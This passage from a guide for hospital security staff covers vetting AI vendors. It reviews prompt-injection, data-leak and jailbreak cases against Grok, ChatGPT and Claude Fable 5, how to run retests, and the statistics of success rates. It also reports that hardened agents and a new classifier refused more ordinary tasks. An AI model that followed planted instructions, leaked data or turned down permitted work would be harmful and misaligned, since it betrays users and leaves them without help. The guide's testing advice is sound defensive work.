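For now, the published frameworks are the most useful product of these laws. When California's governor signed SB 53, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the law requires the largest developers to follow their own safety policies, and that xAI had released a coding model in breach of a policy it had only just published. AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices, had pointed out the breach, which it could not have done without a published policy to compare with the release. xAI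 (2025) has since updated its framework and states that it complies with SB 53, but that is its own assessment.

The frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, so a leak from one hospital's mailboxes will probably fall outside them. Many companies that sell AI products to hospitals are also too small for the state laws to cover, even if a covered developer made the model inside the product. The Illinois audits could provide better evidence because someone other than the vendor will do them, but they are more than a year away.

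### Questions for a vendor

The hospital should put its remaining questions in writing, preferably before it signs or renews a contract. A strong answer contains something the hospital can check later. The answers below are invented examples.

| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you accept reports of a planted-instruction attack that works one time in ten? | "Yes, if it can reach a customer's data. Write to this address, and an engineer will reply within three days." | "Please see the bounty terms on our website." |
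| If the flaw is in another company's model, who reports it? | "We do, within two days. This is the model and version you are using." | "Please contact the developer of the model." |
| How long do repairs take? | "Last year the median for serious AI flaws was 12 days and the longest took 41. Here is the list." | "We acknowledge every report within three business days." |
| How will we hear about a flaw on your own servers? | "We email your security contact within 72 hours of the repair, whether or not the flaw has a CVE." | "We publish CVEs where appropriate." |
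| What did you test on the product we use? | "Planted emails and shared documents, in 2,000 attempts on the current version with your settings. Eleven worked." | "The model did very well in its system card." |
| Who outside your company has checked this? | "This firm tested the assistant in September. You can read its report, including two problems we haven't fixed." | "Leading experts review our safety work." |
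| Which risks do you leave to us? | "Anything the agent does after you turn on automatic approval. Here is the full list." | "Customers should follow best practice." |

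## Testing whether a vendor's fix works

A vendor can give strong written answers and still fix flaws slowly or badly. An organisation can check how the vendor handled previously reported flaws and retest the most important fixes itself.

### Repair records

A repair record needs the dates when someone reported the flaw and when the vendor acknowledged and fixed it. It should also name anyone besides the vendor who confirmed the fix, and show whether the same effect has reappeared. An analyst can fill in most of this from the timelines that researchers publish with their findings.

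| | Whisper Leak | Grok data leak | ChatGPT Lockdown Mode flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | June 2025, to 28 providers | 3 June 2026 | Before 18 September 2026 |
| Acknowledged | Several providers never answered | Yes, with no repair date | By the time of the fix |
| Fixed | OpenAI and xAI in August 2025, Mistral in September, Microsoft in October | Not by 19 August 2026 | 18 September 2026 |
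| Confirmed by someone else | Microsoft verified its own fix | Adversa AI found the leak still working | Check Point retested |
| Seen again | A related leak dates from 2024 | Researchers reported similar flaws in 2024 | Other ChatGPT flaws also exposed user data |

Whisper Leak is the best of these cases for comparing vendors, because the same researchers reported the same flaw to many providers in the same month. Someone who could watch a user's encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, couldn't read the user's chatbot conversation but could work out its topic from the size and timing of the encrypted messages. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested 28 models by trying to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 of the models, it projected that an eavesdropper could find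 a fifth of such conversations among 10,000 times as many others with no false alarms.

Some of the 28 providers declined to fix the flaw, and several didn't respond to repeated reminders. McDonald and Bar Or don't name the providers in either group, so customers of providers other than the four in the table have to ask what their own provider decided. A refusal may be defensible, since some models, such as Amazon's and Google's, leaked less than most in the test, although the researchers still did better than chance on them. The 28 tested models came from only 11 providers, so at least 17 of the notified companies have no published result.

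The four vendors that fixed the flaw took two to four months, counting from June 2025, but that count leaves out an earlier delay. In March 2024, after researchers demonstrated a related leak, the internet company Cloudflare began adding random padding to its AI services' replies to disguise their size. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted similar padding only after the Whisper Leak report, about a year and a half later.

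It is also unclear how well the fixes work. Both researchers work for Microsoft, and *Whisper Leak* (2025), the company's announcement of the research, reports directly verifying a fix only for Microsoft's own Azure service. Microsoft considers the remaining risk there no longer practical. Yet on the model tested, padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect detection.

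Before any fixes, four models scored between 90% and 94%. An eavesdropper trying to find one in ten of the target conversations on those models would have been wrong about at least 97% of the conversations they flagged. But on two of the four, an eavesdropper trying to find only one in twenty would have raised no false alarms. These are projections from limited data, and someone outside Microsoft should repeat the test. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) provides a shared collection of encrypted AI traffic that could help.

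A data leak in Grok was still open when Adversa AI published *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026). If a user asked Grok to summarise a malicious web page, the page's owner could receive the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from that conversation. According to the paper, Adversa AI reported the leak to xAI directly and through xAI's bounty programme on the same day. xAI acknowledged the report without giving details, then didn't answer two further messages in August. The leak still worked 77 days after the first report. Adversa AI sells protection against such attacks and benefits from the publicity, but its timeline is specific enough for xAI to dispute. The timeline ends in August, so it doesn't show whether the leak is still open today.

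One case is not enough to judge a vendor. The same company had fixed Whisper Leak within about two months. In July 2026 a researcher reported that its coding agent, Grok Build, was uploading far more of customers' code than it needed. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the uploads appeared to stop shortly after the report was published, and the company promised to delete the data it had collected. But in an earlier case that resembles the 2026 leak more closely, xAI closed all of a researcher's reports as "Informational", as Willison relayed in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*. An organisation worried about data leaks should give xAI's handling of those reports more weight than its quick response on Grok Build.

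OpenAI's Lockdown Mode shows why the last row of the table matters. This optional ChatGPT setting limits connections to the web and other services, so that a planted instruction has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI announced it for enterprise plans in February and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). Check Point found a flaw that let an attacker steal chat data despite the setting, and in the desktop app the victim didn't have to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw 48 days before The Hacker News reported it on 5 November (*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). Check Point retested the product after the fix, according to Duggan's *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode* (2026).

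That is a good result for a single flaw, but a week earlier another firm had disclosed a different flaw in the same component that could let an attacker take over a user's account. Check Point had also found an earlier way to extract ChatGPT conversations without the user's knowledge, which OpenAI fixed in February with no sign of misuse, according to The Hacker News (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) covers a leak that could have exposed users' email. OpenAI fixed each of these, but a customer should expect more flaws and limit what ChatGPT can reach. Lockdown Mode was not designed to stop every attack, and OpenAI warns that planted instructions can still affect the accuracy of an answer while it is on.

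An analyst comparing repair times needs to include reports that are still open. If a vendor fixes four flaws in ten days each and leaves a fifth open for 200 days, counting only completed repairs gives an average of ten days, even if the vendor never fixes the fifth. The Grok leak should appear as "more than 77 days".

### Running a retest

A retest takes time and often an outside specialist, so a hospital should reserve it for flaws that could cause a serious loss in a product with real permissions. For an email assistant, it could proceed as follows:

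1. Get written permission from the vendor and from the hospital's management. The document should name the testers, the accounts, the dates and the maximum number of attempts, and give a phone number for stopping the test.
2. Set up an isolated copy of the assistant with the same version, settings and permissions as the real one. Fill it with invented patients, and let it send messages only to addresses the testers control.
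3. Run the original case. If an unrepaired version is available, run the case there first, because a test that has never succeeded anywhere may simply be broken.
4. Run variants that the vendor's developers haven't seen. An outside tester can prepare these and keep them confidential.
5. Give the assistant normal tasks and count the false alarms. Some tasks should include harmless instructions, such as an email in which a consultant asks a nurse to forward a file.
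6. Repeat the test after every model update, and whenever the hospital gives the assistant a new permission.

The testers also have to decide what counts as a success. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tried to extract the developers' hidden standing instructions from 1,200 applications on six platforms. They sent each query ten times. When they couldn't check with the developer, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten answers agreed and two reviewers independently confirmed it. This was sensible because a model can invent plausible instructions, which would probably change from one answer to the next.

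A hospital that has planted its own dummy data doesn't need such a strict threshold. It knows what the secret looks like, so a single leak is enough to show that the fix is incomplete. If testers required at least seven leaks in ten attempts, they would have about an 83% chance of missing an attack that works half the time.

The same study gives organisations a reason to retest fixes that only add an instruction to the model. On every platform, more than 80% of the applications leaked, and about 52% of those that leaked already contained instructions meant to prevent it. All six platforms acknowledged the researchers' reports, and two rated the problem as medium severity, but Yang and colleagues concluded that it remained unresolved. Organisations should therefore record a vendor's acknowledgement separately from a fix.

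The test should include ordinary tasks because a vendor can stop many attacks by making the assistant refuse anything unusual. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two standard training methods to harden Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, against planted instructions. The original model completed 39 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the hardened versions completed between 15 and 29. If a hospital's assistant lost that much ability, staff would soon look for a way to switch the protection off.

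Repeating the test matters even when nobody has announced a change. Adversa AI tried a related attack on Google's Gemini to obtain forbidden content. It didn't report the attack to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, but the attack's success rate still fell sharply between June and August. Adversa couldn't tell whether new filters or a new model version had caused the fall. If nobody knows why an attack stopped working, a later update could make it work again.

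### What a clean result proves

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At 95% confidence, the hospital can rule out values of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. For *n* attempts, the highest remaining value comes from solving

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

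When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The test therefore can't rule out a true success rate of about 1%.

| Attempts without a success | Highest rate still plausible | Attacker's chance over 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. If the hospital's risk register had assumed a 2% chance of success per attempt, 300 failed attempts would justify replacing that with a range that has 1% at the top, but not with zero. At 1%, attackers making 40 attempts a year, the hospital's middle estimate, would still have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once that year. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

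The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If testers send one email 300 times to a model that nearly always responds the same way, they learn little more than from sending it once. A more realistic test might send 30 variants ten times each. If the ten results for each variant always agree, the test still has only 30 independent attempts and can't rule out a rate of 10%.

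Partial agreement falls in between. With *m* repeats of each variant and a correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number of attempts is roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If repeats of the same variant have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit on the attack's success rate is about 5.5%. The testers can't measure the correlation if every attempt fails, so it is safer to use the available attempts to test more variants than to repeat each one more often.

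An attacker's attempts may not be independent either. If one email wording in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, an attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success. Trying 100 randomly chosen wordings raises the chance to about 63%. Once attackers know which wording works, they can use it on every organisation with the same assistant. Defences can also make later attempts harder, for example by blocking a sender after the first suspicious email.

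Like the results in a system card, a claim that a product blocks 99% of attacks, or Anthropic's "over 99%" for Fable 5, means little without its test conditions. A customer should ask how many attempts the attackers made, which defences were in place, whether the attackers could adapt, and how often the product blocked legitimate work. The percentage could refer to single attempts or to whole tasks after many attempts, and these can differ greatly.

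He and colleagues built a training system called PIPETTE and tested agents trained with it, and their results depended heavily on the test conditions. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. When attackers could revise their text over about 250 tries, they hijacked up to 10% of the tasks. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure as "more than 99.5% blocked". The 10% figure also needs context, because the researchers had chosen 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected model.

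### When a large collection repeats one attack

Vendors often test against a fixed set of known attacks. These tests help show whether an update has reopened an old vulnerability. They measure security poorly once developers have tuned the product to pass them, because attackers who adapt generally beat defences built around known cases.

A bigger set may not help much. Developers often run automated red-teaming tools against their own agents, then train the agents to resist every attack that worked. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks with the small open model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

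The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three attacks that neither copy had seen. In the worst of the three, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of the three other combinations of model and training method.

The researchers' explanation is that a tool rewarded for successful attacks finds a trick that works and keeps reusing it. Both tools had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on wording, so a rephrased attack could count as a new one. When the researchers sorted the attacks by underlying technique, they found that both collections soon stopped adding many new techniques. An agent trained on thousands of versions of one trick may learn to resist that trick and little else.

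The result is suggestive but not yet firm. Apart from the gap of 19 to 11, the differences were one or two tasks out of 40, and one of those differences favoured the larger collection. Both models were small, so a leading commercial model could respond differently. The comparison was also between two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made either one easier to hijack than an untrained agent.

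PIPETTE rewards its attack tool for finding techniques missing from its collection. The collection scored about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well its techniques explain unfamiliar attacks, while RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.20. A language model did the scoring, and PIPETTE trained its attack tool using a closely related score, so the gap may overstate PIPETTE's advantage. The hardened Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 61.86%, which suggests that better protection doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

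A customer can use this finding without knowing anything about training. If a vendor says it tested against 7,000 successful attacks, the customer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used and how the vendor counted them. The hospital should ask the same question about its own variants, since 300 rewordings of the original email may test only one technique.

### Vendors' figures, contests and outside scans

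Few organisations can run a large retest for every product, so they also have to rely on other people's results.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's own figures | Results on current versions, including some that outsiders can't reach | Attacks the vendor didn't try, and results it chose not to publish | The vendor, if the figures look good |
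| Independent contests | What motivated people achieve when they can adapt | The customer's own data, permissions and settings | Organisers that sell testing, and vendors that score well |
| Outside scans | Signs of unpatched software across many companies | Weaknesses in a model's behaviour and flaws that can't be seen from outside | Companies that sell supplier ratings |

Vendors' figures are most useful when they come with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. A vendor has better access than any outsider and can test a fix before release, but it also chooses the attacks, the number of attempts and which results to publish. A customer can ask for results from the same test before and after the fix, because a low attack success rate afterwards is weak evidence that the fix worked if the rate was already low.

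In contests such as those run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, outsiders compete to make AI systems break their rules. Contestants can learn from failed attempts, so a contest comes closer to a real attack than a fixed test set does. But contestants focus on what wins prizes, so a contest that rewards getting a model to produce forbidden text may reveal little about leaks from an email assistant. The contestants' skill and the number of attempts also vary, which makes it hard to compare models tested in different contests. Gray Swan sells security testing and protection, so it gains when contests show that models are vulnerable, and vendors gain if they can advertise a high ranking.

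eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Black Kite found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies. The figure suggests that many AI suppliers neglect ordinary software maintenance, but Black Kite sells ratings of suppliers' cybersecurity and so benefits if customers worry about this.

An outside scan for unpatched software can't show whether those suppliers' AI products resist planted instructions, which is a separate problem. It may also flag an old server that has nothing to do with customers' data, or miss a serious flaw on an internal system. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, so the 34.2% is not the share of AI companies that will suffer a breach. If a scan flags the hospital's vendor, the hospital should ask which system has the flaw, whether that system handles its data and when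 the vendor will install the patch. A critical flaw on the server that processes patients' emails needs an answer the same day, while one on a separate marketing site can wait for the vendor's next routine update.

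## Planning for a withdrawn service: the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Customers can also lose an AI product that is working normally. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its newest model, Claude Fable 5, for all customers after the US government reacted to a reported jailbreak. No malicious use of that jailbreak is known, but customers were without the model for more than 18 days.

### From release to shutdown

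Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and had stronger safeguards. It passed high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*.

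Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) points out that, according to the model card, the UK institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked only on a limited range of requests.

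Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so that day, adding that other developers' models were also a concern. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

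On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, even an employee in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

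On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

The government's concern started from Anthropic's own warning that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. A trusted company had now reported a way round those safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could be minor. If the bypass did allow that, waiting even a few days could have been dangerous.

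Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not formally review the letter, and that Kessler said they didn't have to.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested less capable models on the same flaws and reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all find them. The researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried on that task could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the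 test.

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security and an adviser to the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model helped them repair the code, and they then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work that no vendor could block without making the model worse at defence.

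Kahn (2026) notes in Fortune that a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same help to look for targets. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on the model's ability to write proofs of concept (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). Security teams use these to understand flaws, but attackers can build on them.

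The accounts largely agree on what the model did but disagree on whether it gave attackers help they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The published evidence favours Anthropic on that point, but it doesn't settle whether the government had other good reasons to act. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also suspected a Chinese-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

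CNAS, a Washington think tank, said the jailbreak's severity remained unresolved because there was no standing process for assessing it. It wants NIST's CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models and match the response to the risk. Its proposed criteria resemble those of the draft CJS scale, but also cover whether a jailbreak still works throughout a long agent task. With such a process, the agencies could have tested Anthropic's main argument before hundreds of millions of people lost access.

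Several facts that an outsider would need to judge the decision are still missing:

- Amazon has not published its report, and Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.
- The government has not published its risk evaluation. Just Security observed in June that it had not released the order or its reasons either, although Bloomberg later obtained the letter.
- Nobody has disclosed what the five other companies told officials.
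- The date on which Amazon first told Anthropic is unknown.
- The reported Chinese access remains unconfirmed, and it is unclear which organisation was involved.

### The repaired model

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help and said that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts. When the classifier blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

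CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but only Anthropic's account of that assessment is public. If the assessment applied equally to the old safeguards, the government shut down a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that this burdens the organisations that most need help, because few of them will qualify for Mythos.

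Even a low rate of false alarms can matter to a coding agent that works in many steps. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of steps, and the blocks are independent, about 39% of 50-step jobs will have at least one step done by the older model. The agent may still finish the job, but not entirely with the model the customer tested. An organisation should log which model answered each request, and repeat its own tests before returning important work to a restored service.

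### What a monitoring team could have known

On 9 June a monitoring team could have read that Fable 5 was new, that the UK institute had jailbroken it quickly, and that Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks. It could also have known that the federal government was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. This was enough reason to keep the old set-up if moving an essential process to Fable 5 in its first week, even though it didn't make a shutdown within three days likely.

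The important events of 11 June took place in private calls. The jailbreak had no CVE and no known attacks, so even a diligent analyst would have had nothing to record.

Anthropic's customers had at most about four and a half hours' notice of the shutdown. The letter arrived at 11:21 p.m. Berlin time on Friday 12 June, and the model went offline at about 4 a.m. on Saturday, so a hospital in Berlin would probably have learned of the shutdown from an error message.

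Better monitoring of attack research would not have prevented the loss. Even a correct rating of the jailbreak could have misled a customer, because the finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, yet it led to a complete loss of service. The loss depended on the government's response and on how much each customer relied on one model.

The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes one customer that was vulnerable to the suspension. Legion, a Californian company, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This is the plaintiff's own description, and Anthropic's older models were still available. But if Legion's product needed Fable 5 to work properly, changing models could have meant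 redesigning and retesting it.

### Listing dependencies and testing a fallback

The hospital can add to its exposure map which processes depend on each model, how long staff could manage without it, and what would replace it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for indirect connections too, such as a sales tool or coding environment that calls the model in the background. It also warned about software that automatically adopts a vendor's latest model. A company with that setting could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday without anyone there choosing to, then lost access on Friday.

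Buying the same model from another supplier would not have helped. The Next Web (2026) reported that the shutdown also affected Amazon's cloud platform. When Anthropic restored its own service, it could say only that the cloud providers would follow as quickly as possible.

The cheapest fallback is often an older model from the same vendor, and Opus 4.8 would have worked in June. But an older model doesn't help a customer that has to leave the vendor altogether, as US defence contractors had to for their Pentagon work after the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Important processes therefore also need a second vendor.

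A less capable model that does the job may be a safer choice than that vendor's most powerful one, because it is less likely to fall under a government order. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and Mayer Brown reports that another developer limited a launch at the government's request in June. An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers would keep running if a vendor switched off its service, although the hospital would have to maintain it.

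The hospital should run a substitute on perhaps 200 past tasks and compare its errors with those of the usual model. It should also repeat its security tests on the substitute. Greenberg Traurig adds that a new model may need review under data handling rules and promises to customers. These checks take days or weeks, so the hospital has to do them before it needs the substitute.

Only some processes justify a second vendor. Suppose losing the coding agent would cost the hospital $8,000 a day, or $144,000 over 18 days. A fallback that takes over after one day would save $136,000. If the fallback costs $15,000 a year to maintain, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of such an outage is above about 11%. Losing a letter-writing tool that saves $500 a day would cost $9,000 over the same period, so the hospital should let clerks write the letters during an outage.

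The hospital can't estimate that probability from the Fable 5 case, because the government has used export controls this way only once. The hospital should also count other ways it could lose the service, such as a long technical failure, the vendor's bankruptcy or the model's retirement. The same fallback would help with all of them.

### Contract terms

Legion's complaint claims a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). That right did not keep the service running. The complaint also accepts that Anthropic took no independent action and was obeying the government, as TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports, which would make it hard to blame Anthropic for breaking the contract. A customer can still negotiate terms that limit the damage:

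| Subject | What to ask for | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A call to the hospital's duty officer within an hour of any order to withdraw the model, if the law allows it | On 12 June this would have given customers a few hours |
| Repair | Daily updates during a suspension, and a written list of changes that could affect normal use | The vendor can't promise when a government will lift an order |
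| Retesting | Five working days to test a repaired model before it replaces the one in use | An emergency may leave only a choice between the new version and none |
| Exit | The right to leave without penalty after ten days without service, a refund of unused fees, and a copy of all settings and logs | A refund doesn't pay for lost work |

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon may lead customers to demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A large bank may get them, while a small hospital may have to accept standard terms and concentrate on preparing its fallback.

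An organisation that has the right to leave a provider may also be unable to leave quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that, about three months after breaking with Anthropic, the Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models. Up to a third apparently remained with Anthropic, even though the department was eager to show that it could do without the company.

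### Rehearsal and existing rules

The hospital should rehearse a withdrawal twice a year, at least once outside office hours. The head of workplace IT first agrees with clinical managers which systems to leave alone, then blocks the main model without warning the teams that use it. Within a set time, the duty officer has to find the list, switch each process to its fallback and tell staff what has changed. The rehearsal should also cover the return to the main model, including the tests a repaired version would need. Greenberg Traurig also recommends recording when access stopped and which model replaced it, which may help if a customer or regulator later asks which model produced a particular result.

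The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires some of this planning from banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Since January 2025, they have had to keep a register of their contracts for technology services and test their continuity plans at least once a year. For services that support critical or important functions, they also need exit plans and contract terms on notice and transition. An AI model supplied over the internet will probably count as a technology service, but the firm's lawyers should confirm this for each contract.

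DORA does not specifically require a second AI model, and a transition period binds the vendor but not a government that orders the vendor to stop. A bank could have every required clause in its contract and still lose the model suddenly. DORA doesn't cover hospitals, but the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers many of them. NIS2 requires measures for business continuity and supply chain security, but its contract requirements are much less detailed than DORA's.
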